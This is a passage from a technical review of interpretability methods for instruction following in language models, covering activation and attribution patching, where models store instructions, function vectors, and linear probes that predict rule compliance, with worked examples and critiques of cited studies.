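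Patching every component separately would still not show what the components do together. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighboring feed-forward blocks at once, the peak effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the separate effects. Combining components can also weaken the effect. In Gemma-3-12B, Thavarasa and Sukumar patched all the attention heads in a range of late layers and recovered only 0.09 of the logit difference. Patching only ten of these heads recovered 0.58, so patching some of the others must have reduced the effect.

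### Estimating patches with gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches at once. It uses gradients, which describe how much the output would change if an activation changed very slightly. A single backward pass, the same kind of calculation that models use in training, gives the gradients for every activation in a run. If a is a component's activation, the exact effect and the estimate are:

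exact effect = D(a_source) − D(a_base)

estimate = (a_source − a_base) · ∂D/∂a, with the gradient taken in the base run

The estimate treats D as linear between the two activations. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections. For a connection from u to v, it multiplies the difference in u's output by the gradient of D with respect to v's input.

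The straight-line estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose D equals an activation a as a rises from 0 to 2.5, then stays at 2.5 for any larger a. If a is 5 in the base run and 0 in the source run, patching lowers D by 2.5. But the gradient at a = 5 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0.

Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. They mix the word vectors of the two prompts in several proportions and average the gradients from the resulting runs:

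EAP-IG score = (u_source − u_base) · (1/m) Σ ∂D/∂(input of v) at x(k), summed over k = 1 to m

where x(k) = x_source + (k/m) · (x_base − x_source)

The symbol x stands for the word vectors of a prompt. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which requires about five times as many gradient calculations as EAP. If a moves evenly from 0 to 5 in the example above, the gradients at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is −5 × 0.4 = −2, fairly close to the true −2.5. Activations rarely move so evenly, so Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. This made the circuits they found more stable across samples of prompts, although different wordings still led to different circuits.

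On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with exact patching scores, and plain EAP scores had a lower correlation on every task. But a high correlation does not guarantee a good circuit. On the task with John and Mary, circuits from exact patching soon reproduced over 80% of the model's behavior, while those from EAP and EAP-IG leveled off at about 60%.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found much larger errors when they changed the written instructions of two robot-control models and compared the estimated effects of patching with the exact ones. The correlation was 0.946 for one model and 0.089 for the other. The second model's estimates were especially inaccurate when the change reversed a direction, such as "left" to "right". In several layers the estimate was near zero or slightly positive, while the exact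 effect was strongly negative. Of the changes they tested, reversing a direction is the most similar to reversing a rule, so this is a reason not to rely on estimates alone.

Attention is a common source of error. If a head already gives nearly all its weight to one word, a tiny change in its query has almost no effect, but a full patch may redirect it to another word. *AtP* (2024) corrects for this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and estimating only what follows, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

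The errors are often concentrated in a few components, which makes them easier to fix. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flags the components whose estimates look unreliable and applies a correction that takes more compute to those alone. In Gemma-2-2B, correcting 19% of the components reduced the median error by 30%. It therefore makes sense to use gradients to find candidates and then patch those exactly. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that the gradient methods EAP and EAP-IG still require an aligned pair of prompts.

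### Reading a curve over layers

Researchers usually plot the effect of a patch against the layer where they made it. For the London and Paris prompts, both ends of this curve are known before the experiment. Before the first layer, patching the forbidden word is the same as replacing "Paris" with "London" in the prompt, so the recovered fraction is 1. After the last layer, the same patch has no effect, because no later layer can move information from that position to others.

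The curve for the last token of the prompt runs the other way, from 0 to 1. It starts at 0 because this token is the same in both prompts. It stays low in the early layers even if the model has already processed the rule, because later layers can still get the rule from other positions in the base prompt. After the last layer, the state at this position alone determines the next token, so patching it necessarily produces the source run's prediction. Every model will show this rise, so a late peak need not mark where the model computes whether to follow the rule.

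*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped internal states between contexts that give a word different meanings, then measured the share of predicted tokens that carried over. For words with unrelated meanings, the share rose from about 0.3 in early layers to 0.75 in middle layers and 0.95 in late ones. The middle-layer result is informative, but any model would show the late-layer result if the patched position is the one that makes the prediction.

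A patch at the last token after the final layer should flip nearly every answer that the model gets right in the source run, which provides a check on patching results. Pola and Balasubramanian found that even at their peak, patches at the last token flipped fewer answers than patches on the instruction's keywords, and they interpret this as a weaker influence. But if last-token patches flip far fewer answers than expected at every layer tested, the result may depend more on which position and layers the patches covered, or how the answers were scored, than on the model.

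The experiment can reveal how the curves change between their two ends. If the curve for the instruction falls in the same layers where the curve for another position rises, information has probably moved from the instruction to that position. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) found this pattern with names in a prompt and certain marker tokens. Patching the names recovered 0.90 at layer 15, 0.56 at layer 16 and nothing by layer 24. Patching the markers recovered less than 0.05 before layer 13 but over 0.9 at layer 16. The two fractions at layer 16 add up to well over 1, so they are not shares of a whole. Either set of states can produce much of the effect at that layer.

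Even a clear handover doesn't show what has moved. By the time patching the last token changes the output, its state might contain the rule, some intermediate result, or just the word "Paris". Thavarasa and Sukumar distinguish the last two with prompts in which transferring the intermediate result would produce a different output from transferring the answer. Their base prompt has a number above 5, so the condition is true and the answer is "dog". If the source prompt changes only the number, both the truth of the condition and the answer change, so either could cause a flip. They therefore also use source prompts with the reversed rule, in which a number above 5 leads to "cat" and any other number leads to "dog".

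When the source prompt has the reversed rule and a number of at most 5, its condition is false but its answer is "dog", the same as the base prompt's. In Gemma-3-4B, copying the last token's state from this source prompt into the base prompt at layers 20 to 22 changed the answer to "cat", which is neither prompt's own answer, in 97% to 100% of cases. The state must have carried the fact that the condition was false, and the model then applied the base prompt's rule to it. From layer 23 onward, the same patch never changed the answer.

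Patching from a source prompt with the reversed rule and a number above 5 gave the opposite result. It flipped no answers through layer 22 and 99% of them from layer 23 on, where the last token carries the answer itself. Using only the simplest source prompt would not have revealed this difference between layers 22 and 23.

The boundary was less sharp in the two larger models that Thavarasa and Sukumar tested. The rule they used also had a single-word answer that the models almost always got right, so the experiment shows how a model applies a rule but not how it breaks one.

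### Controls

The simplest control is to copy an activation from a run back into the same run, which should leave the output unchanged. Patching a control span after the instruction tests whether the effect depends on which tokens are patched. In *Deneb-Vritra*, patching the descriptions, the question and other tokens besides the names and markers never recovered more than 0.05. This makes it much more likely that the names and markers matter because of the information they carry.

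Another control replaces the activation with a random vector of the same length, since a much larger vector would disrupt any model. In Thavarasa and Sukumar's experiment, random vectors flipped only about 2% of answers, excluding cases in which the model no longer favored either permitted word.

A random vector is unlike anything the model normally computes, so another useful control is to copy a real state from a prompt that should not change the answer. Thavarasa and Sukumar used the state from an unrelated prompt whose condition was also true. This flipped about 4% of answers, while the state from a prompt whose condition was false flipped nearly all of them. For the Paris rule, a suitable control would be the state from a prompt that bans "Madrid", which should not stop the model from saying "Paris".

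*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls when patching attention heads. The first takes the states from a prompt with the same rule but different words, so any effect that remains must come from the rule. The second patches the same number of randomly chosen heads, to check whether replacing any dozen heads would have the same effect.

Such controls are especially important for long answers, where small disturbances can have large effects. In Senthil Kumar's experiment, patches to attention and to feed-forward blocks restored compliance about equally often, and the choice of layer made little difference to the gap between the two kinds of rules. This could be because information about the rules is spread throughout the model, or because a model that barely breaks a rule will follow it after almost any disturbance. Patching in states from an unrelated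 prompt would show how often such disturbances restore compliance.

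## Where a model reads and holds an instruction

Before a model can act on an instruction, information must move from the instruction to the position where the answer begins. Pola and Balasubramanian used activation patching to look for the layer where a model stops reading an instruction and starts carrying it out. They call this layer the onset. They tested three Llama models trained to follow instructions, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

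Besides looking up a field and selecting a letter, the models had to attribute quotes. In one prompt, Jack suggests the park and Ben suggests the river, and the model has to name who wanted to go to the park. In the other prompt of the pair, the question is about the river, which changes the right answer from "jack" to "ben". Two-step prompts combine such tasks. In one, Ava suggests the mall and Omar suggests the beach, a list shows that Ava has a cat and Omar has a dog, and the model has to name the pet of whoever suggested the mall.

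For each layer, Pola and Balasubramanian copied the state of the keyword, such as "river", from the source prompt's run into the base prompt's run and recorded how often the answer flipped. In all three models and all three tasks, the flip rate was high from the first layers up to a certain depth and then fell to almost zero. This depth varied between tasks and models, but adding a second step did not systematically change it.

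To assign a layer to the drop, they fitted a step to each curve. Let f(ℓ) be the flip rate at layer ℓ, m₁ the average flip rate up to layer k, and m₂ the average after it. The onset is the k with the smallest error:

error(k) = Σ (f(ℓ) − m₁)² over ℓ ≤ k + Σ (f(ℓ) − m₂)² over ℓ > k

Each side of the split must contain at least two layers. If the flip rates in a six-layer model were 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, a split after layer 3 would give an error of about 0.03 and the other permitted splits would give more than 0.3, so the onset would be layer 3. But this procedure returns an onset for any curve. If the flip rate fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, the onset would be halfway down, although nothing special happens there. The evidence for a sudden change is therefore the shape of the curves, which fall sharply in the single-step tasks and taper off in the two-step ones.

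In the 8-billion-parameter model, patching the last token before the answer had almost no effect until the onset. The flip rate then rose but stayed below the keyword's rate. Patching words from the content, whose states are the same in both runs, flipped no answers at any layer.

### What the onset marks

Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that the model has determined what to do by the onset, and that later layers carry it out without reading the keyword again. Their results support the claim about later layers, since changing the keyword's state after the onset rarely has an effect. But they don't show that execution begins at the onset. Other positions may already have copied the relevant information from the keyword by that layer, and the curve for any patched word has to reach zero eventually.

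The model could also begin executing the instruction earlier. In these prompts, the content comes before the instruction, so the position of "fruit" in the instruction can take in information from "fruit: orange". By a middle layer, its state might already contain "orange". Copying that state into a run that should answer "sigma" would flip the answer, as would copying a state that held only the instruction. In both cases, the flip rate would be high until the later positions had received the answer or the instruction, and then it would fall.

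Words that are not instructions produce the same kind of curve, so a drop like this is not specific to instructions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", where the day is data rather than an instruction. Patching the day at its own position worked in early layers and stopped working after about layer 17.

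The number reaches the last token at about layer 15. Copying the last token's state at that layer from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday" made the model answer "Saturday", which is two days after Thursday, 81% of the time. The day seems to arrive at layer 18, where the feed-forward block adds the two together. In this case, the drop marks the end of copying, and the main computation follows almost immediately. An onset could therefore be close to the start of execution, but establishing that took other experiments.

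In another case, processing started well before the effect of patching dropped. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that ask who held some position and differ only in the year, such as "In 2016". Patching the year had its full effect through layer 15 and almost none from layer 19. But in Llama-2 and Mistral, attention heads began adding information about the year to the state of the entity's name at about layer 6. By the definition of onset above, the model would not have started using the year until at least nine layers later.

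Giving the two prompts different content is a better test of what a patch transfers. Suppose the source prompt lists "glyph: omega" and "fruit: apple" and asks for the fruit, while the base prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and asks for the glyph. If the patch transfers the instruction, the model should answer "orange". If it transfers the finished answer, the model should answer "apple". In Pola and Balasubramanian's pairs, both kinds of transfer would produce "orange".

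Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, ran this kind of test at the last token. Their prompts contain a text and a request, such as a story and a question about the city where it takes place. They took the last token's state at a middle layer from a prompt with a different story and question, and copied it into the base prompt. The models then answered the copied question about the base prompt's story. The state must therefore have contained the question, and the model must have looked up the answer afterwards. This worked with 18 models of 125 million to 70 billion parameters and 15 tasks, including translation and programming. In 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task, the right answer kept more than 70% of its normal probability.

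This is good evidence that, when the answer is in the prompt, models first bring the request to the last token and then retrieve the answer there in later layers. So Pola and Balasubramanian may be roughly right about when execution begins in their look-up task. Their two-step prompts don't help settle this, because the pairs differ only in the keyword for the first step. The model could bring that keyword to later positions at the same depth whether one step follows or two.

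### An instruction stored at a full stop

Bigoulaeva and colleagues asked whether a model forms a usable summary of an instruction before it reads the question. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, each in three versions. The base version was trained only to continue text. The SFT (supervised fine-tuning) version was also trained on example answers to instructions, and the DPO (direct preference optimization) version was further trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

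Four of the eight tasks ask for an adjective's comparative, an adjective's antonym, an animal's typical color, and whether an animal can fly. The other four, from the BIG-bench collection, ask the model to interpret metaphors, understand indirect answers, count objects and recognize sarcasm. The model had to answer each question without the instruction in its prompt. The only information it had about the instruction was the state of the instruction's last token, usually a full stop, which the researchers copied into the filler token.

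They scored each patch by how much it raised the reciprocal rank of the right answer. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the answer is the model's first choice, 1/2 if it is the second, and 1/100 if it is the hundredth. Copying the state at one layer usually helped only a little, but copying the states at two layers sometimes helped much more:

| Model and task | Layers copied | Gain together | Better layer alone |
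|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base, can it fly | 4 and 8 | 0.17 | at most 0.05 |
| 7B SFT, can it fly | 0 and 13 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 7B SFT, comparative | 6 and 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1B SFT, antonym | 3 and 14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the first row, the two layers together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, which could be at most 0.10. Adding a third layer can increase the gain further, as with layers 5, 8 and 10, which together gave a gain of 0.22. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call such effects superadditive.

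This may be because the question's tokens can use a later version of the instruction only after reading an earlier one. In a normal run, they can read from the instruction in every layer. Patching only layer 8 leaves nothing useful for them to read at the filler position in earlier layers. Patching only layer 4 gives them an early version, but the filler can't develop it in the normal way because the instruction's other words are missing. Patching both layers supplies both versions. If this explanation is right, neither patch will do much alone, and measuring one layer at a time will underestimate the importance of both layers.

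Reciprocal rank can make additive effects look like an interaction. Suppose the right answer ranks 100th, and either of two patches alone raises its logit by 2, which moves it to 20th. Together they raise the logit by 4, which moves it to second. The effects on the logit add up, but reciprocal rank rises by 0.04 with either patch alone and by 0.49 with both.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also measured logits, but these don't always support their interpretation. In the 1B base model, copying layer 3 lowered the logit of the right antonym by 5.4, copying layer 5 lowered it by 6.2, and copying both lowered it by 6.3. The joint effect (−6.3) is technically greater than the sum of the separate effects (−11.6), but only because the second patch added so little to the first. Their statistical tests have a similar weakness, because they check whether the joint effect is at least as large as the sum,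 and this can be true when one of the two layers contributes nothing.

The flying task therefore gives the strongest evidence for an interaction, though its average gain is a modest 0.17. That could mean the right answer rose from far down the list to first place in one prompt out of six, or to sixth place in all of them. The instruction for this task also asks for "yes" or "no", so part of the gain may come from learning which two answers are allowed. On the BIG-bench tasks, the gains were close to zero in the 1B SFT and DPO models.

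### Recognizable instructions and usable ones

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also trained a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the activations, to tell which of the eight tasks an instruction described. The probe was right more than 98% of the time on rephrased instructions, so the wording of a task can vary a good deal without making its activations hard to recognize. But all the rephrasings of a task share a topic, so a probe could do well just by telling apart topics such as adjectives, animals, metaphors and sarcasm. The test would be much harder if every instruction were about animals, or if half of the instructions prohibited what the other half requested.

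The probe worked on the base models too. Training a model to follow instructions is evidently not what makes the tasks distinguishable.

A model's internal state can also identify a task without reliably making the model do it. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, using prompts with worked examples and no written instruction. Linear probes could identify the task at tokens throughout the prompt. But when the researchers copied states into prompts without examples, only those from certain tokens, mainly the colon just before an answer, reliably made the model do the task. They describe this as a sustained but inert sensitivity to the task, alongside an active representation that forms when needed.

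In some tasks with several independent parts, the active representation's influence also faded from one part to the next. On two counting tasks, the state from a prompt with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples themselves produced. Because this influence can fade, a model might need to form the relevant state repeatedly to follow a rule that applies to a whole essay. A probe that finds the rule at every token would not show whether the model does this.

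The two studies are compatible because one used written instructions and the other used examples. A written instruction is complete at its full stop, while a model that learns a task from examples can keep updating its estimate of the task. The model's state at an instruction's full stop cannot contain anything about a later question, so the informative finding is that this state can sometimes be enough to help answer that question.

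### Does the stored instruction select a pathway?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also claim that the stored instruction determines which parts of the later layers process the question. To examine this, they developed a method that does not alter the model's activations. Within one run, they replaced every nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result for that input. The model's output then becomes a sum over paths, each leading from one input token through particular attention heads to the answer. There are too many paths to check them all, so they followed each head only to the token it attended to most, and later to the top two or three. They kept a path if it placed the right answer among the model's 100 highest-scoring tokens.

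These paths usually started mainly at the instruction's last token. The exception was the flying task, whose instruction has two sentences. The first asks the model to state whether the animal can fly, and the second asks for "yes" or "no". More paths started at the full stop after the first sentence than at the end of the second. This suggests that the model summarizes each request as soon as it is complete.

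The researchers then compared the heads on these paths across tasks. Almost the same heads were active for each task in the first layers, but the active heads differed more in later layers. They interpret this to mean that the model encodes the instruction through a common process, and the encoded instruction then determines which of several separate processes run.

The comparison fits that interpretation but does little to test it. The instructions for comparatives and antonyms are nearly identical, so activity in the first layers should be similar. The heads in later layers could differ simply because the two tasks have different answers. A direct test would replace the stored instruction, keep the question, and check whether the active heads change to those of the other task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also ran the path analysis only on the 1B models, because larger ones required too much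 memory.

The researchers also argue that base models can store an instruction but need instruction training before the instruction can select a pathway. The results for the flying task are hard to reconcile with this. When they patched one or two layers of the 1B models, the best gain was 0.17 in the base version, compared with 0.05 after SFT and 0.04 after DPO. In the 7B models, training generally increased the effect of patching, which fits the argument better.

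### Instructions and worked examples

If a model stores "which task to do" in one standard form, it should not matter much whether the prompt describes the task or demonstrates it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 50 simple tasks in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* For example, one prompt might say "Map a country to its capital city" and then give "Egypt", while another might list Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago before "Egypt".

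They compared the two using function vectors, which summarize a task as one list of numbers. The procedure starts with prompts that the model answers correctly. The researchers average each attention head's output at the last token over these prompts, then insert the average into a run on an uninformative prompt and measure how much it helps:

effect of a head = p(right answer) with the average inserted − p(right answer) without it

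They add up the averages of the 20 heads with the largest effects to get the function vector. For worked examples, the uninformative prompt contains the same examples with shuffled answers. For instructions, Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with unrelated text of similar probability or with an instruction for another task.

Researchers tested a function vector by adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model while it processed a question on its own. Vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. So the outputs of a few attention heads, averaged over many prompts, carry enough information to make a model do a task that the prompt doesn't describe.

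Of the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples, 7 were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. This is far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would have fewer than one in common on average. The heads for instructions also had smaller individual effects, which suggests that more components are involved in representing an instruction.

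Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone. Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors contain complementary information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so the stronger intervention may explain part of the benefit.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap. They looked for heads whose outputs correspond to words describing the task. For instance, when a prompt asks for Japan's capital, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces a vector that matches "cities" and "towns". On average, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples.

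The two results differ mainly because the researchers selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues chose the 20 heads that did most to produce the right answer. Yang and colleagues chose every head that had a task-related word among its ten best matches in at least 10% of the prompts, which is a fairly loose criterion. A model could easily have many heads that register the topic of a task and fewer that have a large effect on the answer. Yang and colleagues found that the heads they chose do affect answers, but the share of performance those heads accounted for ranged from 10% to 90% across tasks.

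Davidson and colleagues also added function vectors from instruction-trained models to the corresponding base models. This made three of the five base models much better at the tasks, including the 7B version of OLMo-2. These three could evidently use a task representation when given one, so instruction training may mainly improve how a model produces that representation from an instruction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view. Both groups could be partly right, because they took their states from different positions, the end of the whole prompt in one case and the end of the instruction in the other.

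### A request is easier to obey than a rule

These experiments concern which task a prompt requests, and most of the prompts give the model no reason to do anything else. Pola and Balasubramanian's prompts contain both possible answers, and the model's general knowledge favors neither. Davidson and colleagues build their vectors only from prompts that the model answers correctly. The model may pass along information about the instruction in every such case, but this can't explain why a model sometimes breaks a rule.

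Some failures occur when the model reads or holds the instruction. Yang and colleagues found that task-describing heads were more active, on average, when the model answered correctly. When asked who produces the Bluesmobile, a car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes named the film instead of Dodge. Increasing the output of these heads corrected some of the wrong answers. Variengien and Winsor inserted distracting text that made Pythia-12B answer the wrong request, and its accuracy was only 15.5%. Replacing the last token's state with one from a trusted prompt that contained the right request raised accuracy to 97.5%.

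In both cases, the model lacked a strong enough representation of the right task where one was needed. A model that answers "Paris" after being told not to may have the same problem, or its representation of the ban may be good but have too little effect to outweigh the obvious answer. A researcher could tell these apart by patching the forbidden word layer by layer, separately for questions where the model follows the rule and questions where it breaks it. The flip rate would be useless for the second group, because the model answers "Paris" whether the prompt bans "Paris" or "London". The logit difference could still show whether the ban had reached the last token and lowered the score of "Paris", but not by enough to change the answer.

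## Probes that predict whether a rule will be kept

To explain why a model breaks a rule, researchers can look for a difference between kept and broken runs that appears before the model has written anything. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which turns an activation into a score and the score into a probability:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d·h_d + b

p(kept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The numbers h₁ to h_d make up the activation at one layer and position. Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 means 88%.

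To get training labels, researchers run the model on many prompts that contain a rule and check each answer. The label y is 1 if the model kept the rule and 0 if it broke it. Training then looks for the weights that minimize

loss = −(1/n) Σ [y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)] + λ · Σ w²

The first part is large when the probe confidently predicts the wrong outcome, and the second part penalizes large weights.

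An activation in Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers. With only 500 examples, some set of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test the probe on examples that were not used in training. They also need a separate validation set for choosing among probes, because they usually train one per layer, and the best of 32 will look good partly by luck. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) chose the layer, the token position and the penalty λ on validation data and used the test set only once.

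Accuracy can be misleading if a model keeps a rule 90% of the time, because a probe that always predicts "kept" will be right 90% of the time. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a random kept case a higher score than a random broken one. A probe that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5. Suppose three kept cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two broken cases score 0.6 and 0.2. The kept case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

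### What a probe may be reading

A probe that predicts whether a model will follow a rule must be trained on prompts that all contain a rule, with labels that record whether the model followed it. A probe trained to distinguish prompts with the sentence "Do not use the word Paris" from prompts without it should be nearly perfect, because it only has to detect the sentence. It will be just as accurate on prompts where the model goes on to answer "Paris", so its accuracy is not evidence that it can predict compliance.

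Even a probe with the right labels can succeed without detecting anything about how the model handles the rule. In Rana's experiments, the model tended to break the ban when the forbidden word was the obvious answer, so a probe could predict many violations by recognizing easy questions. Researchers can check for this by training a classifier on the prompt's text alone, such as which words it contains. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of whether models have seen test questions in training, compares its probes with the strongest classifier its author could build from surface differences. Researchers can also train the same probe on the activations of a randomized version of the model, a baseline that Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*.

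A probe may also simply memorize words. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task with meaningless labels. If the real task is to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses it wherever the word occurs. "Walk" might count as an adverb throughout. The probe can only learn this by memorizing words, and its accuracy shows how far memorizing gets it:

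selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 7 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

For the Paris rule, a control task could give each forbidden word a random label, so that every ban on "Paris" counts as kept and every ban on "London" as broken. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that a simple lookup table can solve such a task for any word that appeared in training. A more direct check uses different forbidden words for training and testing, so that memorizing them doesn't help. Whole kinds of rules can be held out of training in the same way. If a probe trained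 on bans and length limits can also predict whether a model will follow an instruction to write in lower case, it has probably found something that these rules have in common.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion about a probe. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of its recipes. The prompts never mentioned this rule, so the probe could not rely on its wording. Using the model's internal state just before the answer, the best probe predicted whether each ingredient would be missing with 83.8% accuracy. That is about 19 points better than always guessing the more common outcome (65%), but only 6.4 points better than predicting only from how often each ingredient is missing (77.4%). The second baseline is higher because some ingredients are missing much more often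 than others.

The remaining 6.4 points came almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar. Agarwal suggests that the probe may have recognized the cuisine, since a Scandinavian salmon dish contains no soy sauce with or without a rule. It is also unclear whether the probe's labels reflect a learned rule, because the model left out garlic in only 19% of the cases used for the probe, while the trained models left out all five ingredients in about 90% of dishes in the main test. Agarwal recommends repeating the test with rules such as avoiding an outdated programming function, where a program can check whether the rule applies to the task.

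### Is there a general signal for following rules?

The best-known attempt to predict compliance is by Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* They paired each of 100 tasks with each of five types of instruction, such as including or leaving out a keyword, and gave the prompts to four models. They trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether each answer would follow its instruction. In early layers, before the model began to answer, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 on unseen tasks but only 0.50 to 0.56, close to chance, on unseen types of instruction.

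Heo and colleagues used a probe to find a direction that they call an instruction-following dimension. The name is broader than the results support, because a general signal for following instructions should also work for new types of instruction, and the results don't show that this one does.

The high scores on unseen tasks could even come from recognizing the type of instruction. Suppose a model keeps rule A in 90 of 100 cases and rule B in 30 of 100, and a probe gives every A prompt the same high score and every B prompt the same low one. Rule A accounts for 75% of the kept cases and rule B for 87.5% of the broken ones, so the AUROC is 0.81, counting ties as half. But within each type the AUROC is 0.5, and the probe would have no basis for predicting compliance with a third type. Heo and colleagues found a similar pattern.

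The results don't prove that this happened, because each type could have its own real signal of coming success or failure, which would also fail to transfer. Calculating the AUROC separately for each type, on unseen tasks, would help distinguish these explanations. The problem also arises in practice. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model will be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.82 on newly written problems, but it gave mostly high scores to problems with one kind of cue and mostly low scores to those with another. According to the paper, the combined figure therefore overstates how well the probe distinguishes problems of the same kind.

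Heo and colleagues also added their direction to the models' activations. This improved success rates a little, in one model from 0.58 to 0.64, so the direction has some effect on behavior. They found that it corresponds more to a prompt's phrasing than to its difficulty, which is plausible given how much compliance varied with wording in the word-count experiments by Zhan and colleagues. The probe may partly detect which phrasings tend to work. That is useful for writing prompts, but it is different from detecting whether the model is applying a rule.

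Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, tested the idea of a general signal more directly. They used nine tasks, including writing a certain number of words, leaving out a word, producing valid JSON (a data format) and writing in a formal style. For each task, they trained specialist probes to tell from a model's activations whether a response met the request. They also trained general probes on all nine tasks together. This table gives the average accuracy over all layers and positions, where guessing gives 0.5:

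| Probe | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Leaving out a word | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Topic | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Average of all nine specialists | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| General | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The general probes are only 4 to 8 points worse than the average specialist. A linear probe could do fairly well on all the tasks even if they shared no signal, because it can add up several separate directions, each useful for one task. Testing each specialist on the other tasks is more informative. Most did not transfer well, though some transferred to a few tasks. Llama's topic probe, for example, reached 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and on leaving out a word.

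### Removing one task's information

Rocchetti and Ferrara then removed the information that one task's probe used and measured how well another task's probe still worked. The method trains a linear probe with weights w and removes the part of each activation h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w · h / Σ w²) · w

It then trains a new probe on what is left, removes that direction too, and continues until accuracy falls below 0.55. The effect on another task's probe is

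normalized drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

For example, if removing the sentiment information reduces a topic probe's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70, the normalized drop is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, so the topic probe has lost half its advantage over guessing.

Only a few pairs of tasks showed large drops, and the effects often held in only one direction. In Llama, the topic probe depended on information used by the probes for sentiment and for leaving out a word. Removing the information used by the general probe had little effect on most specialist probes. This is good evidence that the specialist probes don't all rely on one shared linear signal.

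Rocchetti and Ferrara call this causal ablation, but they measured its effect only on a probe. They did not have the language model produce an answer from the altered activations. A model might follow its instructions just as well without the removed information, or fail even though the probe still works. Testing this would require removing the information during a run and counting how many rules the model then breaks. The removed directions may also represent something other than the intended concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe can do better than chance by using a correlated feature when the activations don't contain the concept itself. Removing the directions such a probe uses would remove the correlated feature.

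Another of their tests measured how strongly each task's directions respond to ordinary text, using openings such as "What a beautiful". The response was weak for most tasks in Llama, but in Qwen it was often stronger than the response to prompts with instructions. Qwen's probes therefore seem to use general features of language. Llama's result is harder to interpret because the ordinary text lacked both instructions and the formatting that marks a user's message, and either difference could explain the weak response.

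### Before or during the answer

Heo and colleagues found a signal of compliance before the answer begins, but Rocchetti and Ferrara found almost none. Their probes stayed near 50% accuracy on the tokens between the prompt and the response, rose to between 85% and 95% within the response, and peaked at its final token. They conclude that models monitor their compliance while writing rather than plan it in advance.

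The appendix to their paper undermines this conclusion. The responses were a fixed set of texts, written by four models or taken from existing collections. The models under study only processed each prompt with a response attached. To get examples of failure, Rocchetti and Ferrara paired prompts with correct responses to other requests. For instance, a 20-word sentence became a failed response to a prompt that asked for five words. Half of the examples were successes and half were failures.

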